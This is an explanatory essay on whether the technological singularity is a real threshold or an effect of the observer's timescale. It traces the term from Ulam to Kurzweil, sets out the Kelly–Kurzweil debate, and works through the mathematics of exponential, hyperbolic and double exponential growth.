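# Is the technological singularity a real threshold or an effect of the observer's timescale?

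## What is meant by a technological singularity, and what would make it a threshold?

The technological singularity is a proposed future point or period at which technological change becomes infinitely fast, unpredictable or transformative. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it, because once machines are better than people at designing machines, the speed of human thought would no longer limit progress. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, often because its value grows without limit. For example, the function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0.

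Some writers treat the technological singularity as a real point in the future, with a date that people can estimate. Critics answer that accelerating change always looks steep ahead and flat behind, so the supposed point moves with the observer. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, partly because the word has gained several meanings since the 1950s.

### History of the term

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in *John von Neumann* (1958), his obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Later writers often quote these words as von Neumann's own, but they are Ulam's one-sentence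 summary of the conversation. Ulam did not explain what made the singularity "essential" or what would stop human affairs from continuing.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism he called an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out the next step. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can produce one better than any that people can produce. If people built the first such machine, it can therefore produce one better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on, which is why Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Good thought it more likely than not that someone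 would build one within the twentieth century (quoted on organism.earth), but no one did.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge connected the word "singularity" to the mechanism. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, then wrote about it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, comparing it to the centre of a black hole. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a longer essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He named four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event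 came before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil (2005) calls the singularity "a future period" in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. He attributes this change to the long exponential growth of information technology, which he expects to end in a merger of human and machine intelligence.

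### Three claims under one name

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. Three claims matter most in deciding whether the singularity is a threshold.

The boldest claim is that change becomes infinitely fast at some date. Chalmers reports a version that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985 and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky shortened in a 1996 article. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines as able as people take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The infinite series of doublings adds up to four years. Chalmers thinks this process would deserve to be called a "singularity", but points out that it could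 not continue forever under the known laws of physics. Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete. Sandberg writes that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible.

None of the four writers who made the word famous claimed that anything becomes infinite. Ulam wrote only of an appearance of approaching a singularity. Good's intelligence explosion leaves human intelligence far behind, which requires a large gap but not an infinite one. In his lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the choice of word by defining a singularity as a place where some regularity breaks down, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Kurzweil expects growth so steep that it will look vertical to people without technological enhancement, but adds that the rates "will still be finite". He also argues that in information technology the rate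 of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially, though even that gives a finite value at every date.

A second claim, made mainly by Vinge, is that nobody can predict the future beyond some point. Vinge's 1993 essay describes science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully and ran into "an opaque wall across the future". They could once have placed this wall millions of years ahead, but now they found it close. Yudkowsky (2007) gives the reasoning behind the strong form of the claim: to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you must play chess at its level, and likewise only a superhuman mind could foresee what a superhuman mind will do. Vinge's 2005 notes make the milder claim that what lies beyond is "less knowable/predictable than before".

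Ulam's sentence fits this second claim better than the first, and Vinge read it that way. Good touched on the claim when he said that the machine would transform society "in an unimaginable way". Kurzweil accepts it only in part. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) answers the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that an exponential curve has no special point, and calls it difficult but not impossible to see past the singularity. Unpredictability is hard to treat as a fixed threshold because it depends on the forecaster as well as the future. Two forecasters with different knowledge, or at different dates, may well become unable to predict events at different points.

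The remaining claim, made by Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, is that machines will pass human ability and that life will change profoundly as a result. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and technical progress without it would bring only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. He therefore distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Kurzweil and Vinge differ over how sudden the change will be. Vinge took seriously a "hard takeoff", a transition that might last less than 100 hours and give no clear warning. He placed Kurzweil among the writers who describe a "soft takeoff", which takes years and may have no agreed beginning or end. Chalmers treats Good's intelligence explosion as the core meaning of "singularity", whether or not any quantity becomes infinite.

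Some of these claims could be true and others false, and their strong forms even conflict, as Yudkowsky argued in 2007. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the arrival of machines cleverer than people. This assumes that the future after that arrival is predictable, which contradicts the second claim, and that progress keeps its old pace when far faster minds are doing the work, which contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion. Similarly, an argument against infinite speed does not refute the other two claims. Sandberg complains that many people have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they took "singularity" in its mathematical sense.

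### Growth rates, doubling times and the two kinds of axis

The dispute is about how things grow. The growth rate of a quantity is its increase per unit of time, as a fraction of its present size. The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double. Exponential growth is growth at a constant growth rate, so the doubling time never changes and the quantity does not reach infinity in finite time.

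Take a quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every ten years:

| Years elapsed | Quantity | Gain over the next ten years | Gain as a share of the quantity | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 100% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 400 | 400 | 100% | 2.6 |
| 30 | 800 | 800 | 100% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 102,400 | 102,400 | 100% | 5.0 |

The growth rate is about 7.2% a year throughout, which means a gain of about 7 units in the first year and about 7,350 in the year after the hundredth. A quantity that starts at N₀ with doubling time T reaches N₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t. Exponential growth can correctly be called "speeding up", because the yearly gain rises without end, or "steady", because the growth rate stays constant. A good deal of the argument about the singularity comes from switching between these two descriptions.

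The last column of the table shows why many charts of growth use a logarithmic axis. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3. Each doubling of a number adds the same amount to its logarithm, about 0.3.

Equal distances represent equal additions on a linear axis and equal multiplications on a logarithmic axis. If one centimetre on a linear axis represents 100 units, the quantity in the table starts one centimetre above the base of the chart and ends the century more than ten metres up. If one centimetre on a logarithmic axis represents a tenfold increase, the same curve rises three centimetres over the century, in a straight line. When the vertical axis is logarithmic and the time axis is linear, a straight line means exponential growth, and a steeper line means a higher growth rate.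 A line that bends upward means the growth rate itself is rising, as in hyperbolic growth, the simplest kind of growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

A logarithmic axis shows proportional growth clearly but obscures absolute size. Kurzweil's reply to Kelly gives the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. It once grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in three doublings, and only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, another three doublings took the network from 10 million to 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, though the second changed the world far more.

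Some charts also put time on a logarithmic axis, counting backwards from the present, so that each step covers a tenth as many years as the one before. Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer this way, with the time until the next milestone on a second logarithmic axis, and the points fell close to a straight line. On a linear time axis, the same milestones crowd together at the right-hand edge, and nearly all of them seem to have just happened. A straight line on such a chart does not mean exponential growth, and Kurzweil himself rejects extending it into the future. The axis also cannot show zero years ago, and whoever draws the chart has to choose the date that counts as the present.

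### What would count as a threshold

A threshold is real in the strong sense if observers at different dates, using different clocks and measures, all place it at the same point. A coastline passes a similar test, but the horizon at sea fails because each sailor sees it at a location that depends on the sailor's own position.

A proposed threshold can fail each part of the test separately. If observers in 1900 and 2000 both see a wall of change a few decades ahead, the wall's position depends on when they are looking. Someone who counts calendar years may find an end point that disappears if they count generations of machines instead. And a point that stands out in one measure of progress, such as the number of inventions, may not stand out in another, such as that number's percentage growth.

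A candidate can pass one part of the test for a threshold and fail another. One of the nine meanings of "singularity" that Sandberg lists is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Sandberg models the growth of knowledge this way with the equation X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is knowledge, X′ is the gain per unit of time, K is the upper limit on what anyone can know, and r is a constant. The gain is largest at the midpoint, when X is half of K, and observers in any century who know the curve will agree on that date. But the percentage growth rate, X′ divided by X, is r(K − X), which falls from the start. An observer who tracks it sees a long decline with nothing to mark the midpoint.

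A threshold can also be real in a weaker sense, relative to something outside the curve, such as human abilities or human lifetimes. Kurzweil tells a parable about lily pads that double in number every few days. The owner of a lake sees pads on less than 1% of the water, goes on holiday, and returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead, since seven doublings multiply the pads by 128. The pads double at the same rate throughout, but the lake is finite, so there is a day when they cover it. That day is the same for everyone who watches, although it would come later on a larger lake.

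Human ability could be a threshold of this kind. Good and Vinge both place theirs at the point where machines overtake people, which does not require acceleration. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays constant. Machines still overtake people, and this may seem sudden to observers who pay little attention to differences among minds less able than their own.

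Another way to define the threshold is to compare the pace of technological change with the length of a human life. Kurzweil remarks that a generation of technology once outlasted a human generation and now takes only a few years. The date of such a crossing depends on lifespan, so it would be different for beings who live eight hundred years instead of about eighty. This kind of threshold also requires the growth rate to rise, which overtaking human ability does not. Under steady exponential growth the doubling time is constant, so it can't shrink from longer than a lifetime to shorter than one.

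## Why does steady exponential growth look the same from every point on it?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, gave the best-known argument that the singularity moves along with the observer. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay posted in early 2006 on The Technium, his online book in progress, he calls the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us". Kelly argues that the near-vertical stretch of an exponential curve always seems to lie just ahead, both to anyone who drew the curve in the past and to anyone who draws it a thousand years from now.

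Kelly still holds this view. He reissued the essay in early 2026 with a preface that calls the singularity an ongoing illusion, and he repeated the argument that September on the Futurology podcast. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026), Nils Gilman's account of the interview, summarizes the argument as the claim that an exponential seems about to take off wherever you stand on it.

The essay's central argument is about exponential curves, and a few lines of algebra are enough to check it. The essay also discusses a chart of historical milestones and whether people could notice a great transition while living through it.

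### The proof

Write exponential growth as A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the quantity at time zero, k is the constant growth rate and e is about 2.718. Now move the observer s years later:

A(t + s) = A₀e^(k(t + s)) = e^(ks) × A(t)

The later observer, s years after the first, has the same curve with every value multiplied by the fixed number e^(ks). If both observers measure everything as a multiple of its value in their own year, that number cancels and their charts are identical. For an observer in year t, the value h years away is charted as A(t + h)/A(t) = e^(kh), which depends on how far the observer looks ahead or back but not on the date.

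Take a quantity that doubles every two years. Ten years contain five doublings, and 2⁵ is 32.

| Observer's year | Ten years earlier | Observer's own year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 2016 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 2026 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 1,048,576 |
| As a multiple of the observer's own year | 1/32 | 1 | 32 |

All three observers find that half of the present quantity arrived in the last two years, and about 97% in the last ten. All three can also expect the next decade to add 31 times as much as all of history before it. Each might reasonably conclude that progress was slow until recently and is about to explode. *The Singularity is Nonsense*, a critique of Vinge's use of the word, concludes, as Kelly does, that an exponential curve has no "singular" points because every part of it resembles every other part.

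The converse also holds, and it matters for judging Kelly. A quantity that grows in any way other than exponentially, whether faster or slower, will look different from at least some points on its curve. To see why, suppose that a curve looks the same to every observer, so that waiting s years always multiplies the quantity by the same factor, g(s). Waiting s years and then u more has to give the same result as waiting s + u years, so g(s + u) = g(s) × g(u). The only continuous positive functions that satisfy this equation have the form e^(ks), so the curve must be exponential.

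### The knee of the curve

Kurzweil described exponential growth as slow and almost unnoticeable at first, then explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". Critics objected to this phrase before Kelly wrote his essay. *singularity is near* (2005), a blog post by a reader who had reached page 10 of Kurzweil's book, answers that exponential curves do not have knees. If you redraw one at a different scale, the bend moves, but it always appears near the right-hand edge. The post quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson, who had noticed that if you plot the curve again five years later, the apparent knee will have moved forward by five years.

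Philip Winston later illustrated the point with a set of charts, which Kelly added to his essay. The first panel shows thirty years of progress as a curve that ends almost vertically, as the singularity is supposed to. The next panel extends the curve by ten years, so the old end point lies on the flat part and a new vertical stretch appears at the edge. Another extension flattens that stretch too. The last panel uses a logarithmic axis, where the whole curve is a straight line and no point stands out.

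Winston assumed that the quantity doubles every year, so ten extra years multiply it by 1,024. If both drawings are ten centimetres tall, the old end point drops from the top of the first to about a tenth of a millimetre above the base of the second.

On a square chart whose top is the final value, the curve's slope at the right-hand edge is about 0.69 times the number of doublings shown, regardless of the calendar date. The curve therefore ends at an angle of about 74 degrees on a chart with five doublings, and about 87 degrees on one with thirty.

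The curve's angle never reaches 90 degrees, however many doublings the chart covers. Kelly overstates when he writes of an "infinite slope" at any end point and says that every point on an exponential is a singularity. Mathematically, no point is a singularity, because the quantity and its slope are finite at every date. This correction supports his conclusion, because an exponential curve has no singularity to approach.

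In a comment under *singularity is near*, Keith Duggar corrects the post's claim that exponential curves are "scale-free", meaning that they have no natural scale. He points out that they have a natural timescale, which can be expressed as the doubling time. The curve looks the same from any date, but how steep it looks depends heavily on the length of time the observer considers. With a two-year doubling time, someone who looks one year ahead sees growth of 41%, which is fast but manageable. Someone who looks a century ahead sees fifty doublings, or growth by a factor of about a million billion. Two people in the same year can therefore disagree about whether the curve is nearly vertical, and both can be right, because their charts cover different lengths of time.

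### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied to Kelly on 3 May 2006 and conceded most of the mathematics. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth, that it looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is "not a discrete event". He explained that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that hides what is inside from anyone outside, where densities are large but finite.

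He did not accept that this makes the singularity an illusion. Exponential growth is smooth, he wrote, but its effects become explosive "once the curve reaches transformative levels". He illustrated this with the Arpanet, where three doublings mattered to few people while the network was small, but another three, ten years later, mattered to the whole world. Each doubling took a year, so both periods can lie on a single exponential curve. The first period began with 10,000 computers, and ten yearly doublings multiply that by 1,024, to about 10 million, where the second period began. The growth rate is the same in both periods, but the first added 70,000 computers and the second added 70 million.

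The two men disagree over the factor e^(ks), which is 1,024 in the Arpanet example. Kelly has to divide it out to make the observers' charts match. This is legitimate if the question is about the shape of the curve. But for most practical questions the factor matters, because the network's effect on the world depends on how many people it connects, not on how that number compares with last year's.

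Still, the Arpanet example does not show where a threshold lies. Kurzweil does not say at what size, between 80,000 and 10 million computers, the network became transformative. In 2005, a commenter under *singularity is near* had suggested that the "knee" is the point at which a technology begins to affect most people's daily lives. For the internet, he placed it between the first magazine covers about the "information superhighway" and the year 2000. He admitted that this kind of knee is hard to define formally, and that by "most people" he meant most people in the developed world. Counting the whole world's population would give a later date.

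### Thresholds in level

Kelly's argument rules out a threshold in rate on any exponential curve, meaning a point where the growth itself changes, for example where the percentage growth jumps. The growing quantity can still reach a threshold in level, which is a fixed amount, as the lily pads in Kurzweil's parable eventually cover the lake.

Suppose something important happens when the quantity in the table of three observers reaches 1,048,576. The observer in 2006 calculates that this is fifteen doublings, or thirty years, away. The observer in 2016 calculates twenty years and the one in 2026 calculates ten, so all three predict 2036. In general, the wait is T × log₂(L/A), where T is the doubling time, A is the present quantity, L is the threshold, and log₂(L/A) is the number of doublings needed to get from A to L. The wait gets shorter as time passes, but the apparent wall on the chart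 stays the same distance away.

A logarithmic axis does not remove this kind of threshold either, because the curve still crosses the threshold in 2036.

The point at which machines match human researchers is a threshold of this kind, if the relevant ability can be measured. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes the explosion in Vinge's fiction this way, with AI becoming godlike almost as soon as it reaches a certain level of capability.

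In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil says that several methods of estimating the computation needed to reproduce the brain's functions gave between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that he used the highest figure to be cautious. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, gives about 10¹⁹ for a simulation that includes the complex behaviour of every neuron. It predicts that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, and that one cent would buy the same computing power around 2037.

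Because growth is exponential, even a large disagreement about the level of a threshold makes only a moderate difference to its date. The estimates of 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ differ by a factor of 1,000, which is ten doublings, or ten years if computing power doubles every year. But somebody has to choose both the level and the price. Reasonable people could choose $1,000 or one cent, and on Kurzweil's figures that choice moves the date by fourteen years. The figures also cover only hardware. Kurzweil argues separately that studying the brain will supply the software, but a computer with enough power and no suitable program would pass his threshold without matching human abilities.

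Kelly's essay contains a threshold in level too, though he doesn't call it one. He divides minds into three types. A Type 1 mind can imagine another intelligence but can't create a copy of itself. A Type 2 mind can create artificial minds, but none much smarter than itself. A Type 3 mind can create one smart enough to make the next generation smarter still. Only a Type 3 mind can start an intelligence explosion, and Kelly says people merely assume their minds are of this type. He notes that a chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant and still can't make a mind smarter than its own.

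Kurzweil answers that chimpanzees fall just below the threshold because they lack the prerequisites for technology, including a thumb that can handle objects precisely. Humans have these prerequisites and are already modelling parts of their own brains. Kelly and Kurzweil disagree about whether humans are above the threshold, but neither man's argument on this point concerns the shape of a growth curve.

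Winston accepted the distinction as well. He believed that a computer twice as fast is only a little more useful, so exponential growth in computing power feels like linear progress to users. But he added that this was no argument against a singularity. If there is a level at which machine intelligence becomes possible, steady progress will reach it, whatever the pace feels like.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in 2026 that reaching the level would probably not cause a sudden change. He was discussing a chart from the AI company Anthropic that tracks how much of its research work AI has taken over. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, he writes, but they release software only moderately faster, although many people had expected their output to explode. He expects automating research to have a similarly moderate effect, because people will still do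 the work that nobody can specify clearly enough to hand over, and this will slow the rest.

Narayanan acknowledges that his argument is a forecast from one precedent, and it covers the automation of separate tasks. He treats a closed loop, in which AI systems build their successors without people, as a different and more dangerous case. Closing the loop would also be a threshold in level, but a higher one than those for most of the tasks on Anthropic's chart.

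### Phase transitions

A reader commenting on the 2026 reissue made a related objection, which Kelly largely accepted. The reader agreed that no point on a smooth exponential has a special growth rate, but thought the real question was whether new forms of coordination would appear and reorganize everything beneath them. This would be a phase transition, in which a gradual change in one thing causes a sudden change in how a system is organized. Such a change would be real however the axes of a chart were scaled.

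A quantity can change smoothly and still reach a real threshold. If you cool water steadily, its temperature falls smoothly to 0°C, where the water begins to freeze. A graph of the temperature up to that point gives no sign that 0°C is special, but the water freezes there whichever axes the graph uses.

Kelly replied that the reader was right. He wrote that the original idea of a singularity concerned a phase transition and had nothing to do with exponential curves. He admitted that he, like others, had confused it with the intelligence explosion, which is only one way a transition might happen, and thought it would be better to separate the two ideas. He also agreed that a phase transition could happen any day, long before the singularity.

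Kelly's position changed less than it may seem. In 2006 he had already called the coming shift to another level "real", and had denied only that people would perceive it while it was happening. In 2026 he conceded that his argument about curves does not bear on that shift. The reader's case is also incomplete, because it does not identify which quantity corresponds to temperature or the value at which society would "freeze". Without these, the analogy shows that smooth growth could lead to an abrupt change, but gives no reason to think that one is near.

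### The premise of constant growth

Kelly's argument about rates holds only if growth is exponential. He writes that the singularity is near at every point "as long as you are in exponential growth". Slower growth would break the symmetry, and Kurzweil warns against extending an exponential trend without checking that the technologies behind it can continue to improve. Faster growth would break it too, and that possibility matters more for the singularity.

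Kurzweil's own model is faster. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* begins with two assumptions: computing power is proportional to knowledge about how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power. Together they give ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds that the resources people devote to computing are also growing exponentially. If W is knowledge, the equation becomes

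dW/dt = c × e^(rt) × W

where c and r are constants and dW/dt is the gain in knowledge per unit of time. The growth rate is now c × e^(rt), which rises with time, and the result is what Kurzweil calls "double exponential" growth.

The forecasts in the appendix have the same feature. In them, the computing power that a dollar buys increases 100,000-fold between 2023 and 2037, and another 100,000-fold by 2049, when $1,000 buys the computing power of ten billion brains. The first increase takes fourteen years and the second takes twelve, whereas on an exponential curve they would take equally long.

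There is independent evidence for a rising growth rate, at least in computing. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* re-examines six trends that Koh and Magee treated as exponential in 2006, with a constant rate of progress for each. It follows the record performance at each date and allows the rate to change. In all six cases, the doubling time became shorter. Winston knew that some of Kurzweil's data bend upwards on a logarithmic axis, but he left the bend out of his panels, which show plain yearly doubling. The panels therefore represent exponential growth fairly, but not everything that Kurzweil was describing.

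A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of *The Singularity Is Always Near* objected mainly to the reissued essay's assumption of a constant growth rate. He called it "a bit of a straw man" because growth rates rise in mathematical models of the singularity and in the long history of economic growth. He agreed that physical limits rule out a true infinity, but thought growth could follow a curve with a fixed end date for many orders of magnitude before reaching those limits.

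Observers can tell where they are on a growth curve if the doubling time shrinks. According to Kurzweil, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it, and every year by 2005. At those rates, it would grow about 10 times in a decade at the first date, 32 times at the second and 1,024 times at the third. These ratios alone are enough to put the three dates in order, which would be impossible under steady exponential growth because the ratios would all be the same.

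## How does growth with a fixed end date differ from exponential growth?

Kurzweil reports that the doubling time for computing power keeps falling. A falling doubling time can reach zero at a date that anyone can calculate in advance from the equation, or it can shrink forever while the quantity stays finite at every date. Both kinds of growth eventually overtake every exponential, and people often confuse them.

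### The equation and its end date

One equation covers exponential growth and the simplest growth with an end date:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is the quantity, dA/dt is its gain per unit of time, k is a positive constant, and r sets how strongly the gain depends on A. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes that economists typically use this form to allow for increasing or decreasing returns. If r = 0, the gain is the same every year and growth is linear. If r = 1, doubling A doubles the gain, and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the gain.

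Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k × A^(r−1). For r = 1, this is the constant k. For r = 2, it is k × A, so the growth rate doubles whenever A does.

To find out when A reaches a given size, work out how long each small gain takes. A gain of dA takes a time of dA/(k × A^r). The time needed to grow from the starting size A₀ to a larger size A is the sum of all these small times, which is an integral:

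t = ∫ dA/(k × A^r), from A₀ to A

For r above 1, the integral comes to

t = [1/A₀^(r−1) − 1/A^(r−1)] / ((r−1) × k)

Now let A increase without limit. The term 1/A^(r−1) shrinks to zero, and what remains is finite:

t* = 1/((r−1) × k × A₀^(r−1))

This is the singular date t*, counted from the day when the quantity was A₀. The quantity passes every finite size before then. For r = 1, the same integral gives t = ln(A/A₀)/k, where ln is the natural logarithm. This time grows without limit as A grows, so exponential growth has no singular date.

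Rearranging for A gives the curve itself:

A = A₀ × (t*/(t* − t))^(1/(r−1))

The quantity varies inversely with a power of the time left, t* − t, which makes this hyperbolic growth.

Growth has a singular date even when r is barely above 1. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) set k and A₀ to 1 and tried exponents between 1 and 2. The singular date is 1 unit of time away when r = 2 and 100 units away when r = 1.01. The date moves further away as r approaches 1, but disappears only when r is exactly 1.

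### An example with 100 years left

If r = 2 and a quantity starts at 1 and grows at first by 1% a year, then k is 0.01, t* is 100 years, and the curve is A = 100/(100 − t). Each doubling takes half the time left before t*, so the first takes 50 years, the second 25, and the third 12.5.

The table compares this curve with an exponential that also takes 50 years over its first doubling.

| Years elapsed | Hyperbolic quantity (r = 2) | Hyperbolic growth rate, per year | Exponential quantity |
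|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 25 | 1.33 | 1.33% | 1.41 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 2 |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 2.83 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 3.36 |
| 99 | 100 | 100% | 3.94 |
| 99.9 | about 1,000 | about 1,000% | 3.99 |
| 100 | no finite value | no finite value | 4 |

After ten doublings, the hyperbolic quantity is 1,024 times its starting size, and about 36 days remain before the end date. After twenty, it is more than a million times its starting size, and about 50 minutes remain. The exponential quantity has only quadrupled by year 100.

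For the first 50 years, though, the exponential curve is higher. Sornette and Cauwels (2014) point out in *Financial bubbles* that hyperbolic growth can be deceptive because it is less steep than exponential growth for most of its course. Slow growth today is therefore weak evidence against a fixed end date.

Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time if each takes half as long as the one before, because 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … adds up to 100. Solomonoff's series of ever shorter doublings works the same way. In Sornette and Cauwels's version, a population of two starts growing at 2% a year, and the rate doubles each time the population does. The doublings take 34.65 years, 17.33 years, 8.66 years and so on, adding up to 69.3 years. With the smooth equation, the same starting rate would give a singular date after only 50 years, because the rate rises continuously rather than only at each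 doubling.

The hyperbolic formula has no meaning after the singular date. In the example, it gives a quantity of −100 one year past that date. According to *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011), the essential difference between the two models is that a singular curve stops at its singular date, while an exponential has a value at every date.

A singular curve can be a useful model even if, as Ord expects, something stops the real process before t*. If the quantity in the example followed the curve until it reached 1,000 times its starting size, it would be only about five weeks from t*. If it stopped growing then, t* would still be a good forecast of when the growth ended, although the quantity never became infinite.

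A dripping tap shows how the date of a singularity can mark a real event. As a drop hangs, its neck gets thinner. This puts the neck under more stress, so liquid flows out of it faster and it thins further. Sornette and Cauwels describe this feedback as ending in a singularity in finite time, when the neck breaks and the drop falls.

### Why observers at different dates agree

The growth rate at any moment, g, is k × A^(r−1), so the formula for the singular date can also be written as

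time left = 1/((r−1) × g)

An observer who knows r needs only the present growth rate, g, to calculate the date. In the example, where r = 2, the time left is 1/g, and observers in different years all predict year 100. One in year 0 measures 1% growth and expects 100 more years, one in year 50 measures 2% and expects 50, and one in year 90 measures 10% and expects 10.

Kelly's argument therefore fails for hyperbolic growth, because these observers see different curves ahead. The observer in year 0 expects the quantity to double over the next 50 years, while the observer in year 50 expects it to pass every finite size over the same length of time.

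In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) call a singularity of this kind "movable" because its date depends on the starting conditions. When r = 2, for example, a quantity that starts twice as large reaches its singular date in half the time. Once growth has begun, the date is fixed and does not depend on the observer.

The observers do have to use the right value of r. The next table shows what they would predict for the same curve with the wrong value.

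| Observer's year | Growth rate | Predicted date with r = 2 (correct) | Predicted date with r = 3 | Predicted date with r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | year 100 | year 50 | year 200 |
| 50 | 2% | year 100 | year 75 | year 150 |
| 90 | 10% | year 100 | year 95 | year 110 |

Observers who use r = 3 have to keep postponing their predicted date, even though the true date never moves. A record of postponed predictions is therefore not enough to show that there is no singular date.

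The opposite mistake is to assume r = 2 when growth is really exponential. If the growth rate stays at 1%, the formula always gives 100 years remaining, so the predicted date moves one year later every year, which is the illusion Kelly described.

### Faster than exponential, with no end date

In the equation dA/dt = k × A^r, all growth faster than exponential has a singular date. Ord shows that this is peculiar to powers of A. He considers the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f is any rule that gives the speed of growth at each size.

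Growth is super-exponential if the growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit as A increases. For a singular date, the growth rate has to rise fast enough that the total time needed to reach infinity is finite. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the requirement is that

∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity, is finite

Ord calls this the blow-up condition and adds that f(A) must be positive at every size, since growth would otherwise stop at a finite size. Mathematicians call this kind of test an Osgood-type condition. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, states that for positive f the condition is necessary and sufficient for blow-up, and that the integral equals the time until the singular date.

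The equation dA/dt = k × A × log(A), where log is the natural logarithm, gives super-exponential growth that is not singular. The growth rate of A is k × log(A), which rises without limit. But log(A) grows exponentially, at the constant rate k, so both log(A) and A are finite at every date. This is double exponential growth, in which the exponent grows exponentially.

For example, suppose that A starts at 2 and first doubles after 50 years. It then squares itself every 50 years:

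| Years elapsed | Quantity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 50 | 4 |
| 100 | 16 |
| 150 | 256 |
| 200 | 65,536 |
| 250 | about 4.3 billion |

The first four doublings take about 50, 29, 21 and 16 years, and the tenth takes about 7. The doubling time approaches zero, but the later doubling times shrink roughly in proportion to 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, so their sum has no upper limit. A million doublings would take nearly 1,000 years, whereas the hyperbolic curve completes all its doublings in 100 years.

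Kurzweil knew that powers above 1 lead to a singular date, and he rejected them. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he writes that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite. He prefers an equation with a W × log(W) term, where W is knowledge, and defends it by comparing knowledge to a network. If each of n users gains a benefit proportional to log(n), the network's total value is proportional to n × log(n). Ord suggests a similar mechanism for AI research, where each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers.

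Both men give reasons why the logarithm is plausible, but neither measures it. Ord also warns that the range of equations between exponential and singular growth is narrow. If researchers duplicate each other's work, or if new ideas become harder to find, growth could easily fall outside that range.

Moravec explored the boundary between growth with and without a singular date. His equation dx/dt = x × (1 + log x) gives double exponential growth without a singular date. When he squared the bracket, he got a singular date. When he instead multiplied by a factor that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of x, he got triple exponential growth, still without a singular date.

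Singular growth does not have to be hyperbolic either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, but this holds only if f is a power of A. Ord's counterexample is f(A) = e^A, whose curve lags behind every hyperbola until the last moment, then reaches infinity at a finite date.

### Why a finite record cannot settle the question

The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every size up to infinity, but a record covers only the sizes that the quantity has already reached. Suppose someone has tracked the quantity in the hyperbolic example perfectly for 99 years, and its growth rate is now 100% a year. Their record can't show whether the rate will keep rising with the quantity, which would put the singular date one year away, or stay at 100%, which would make growth exponential from then on, with no singular date.

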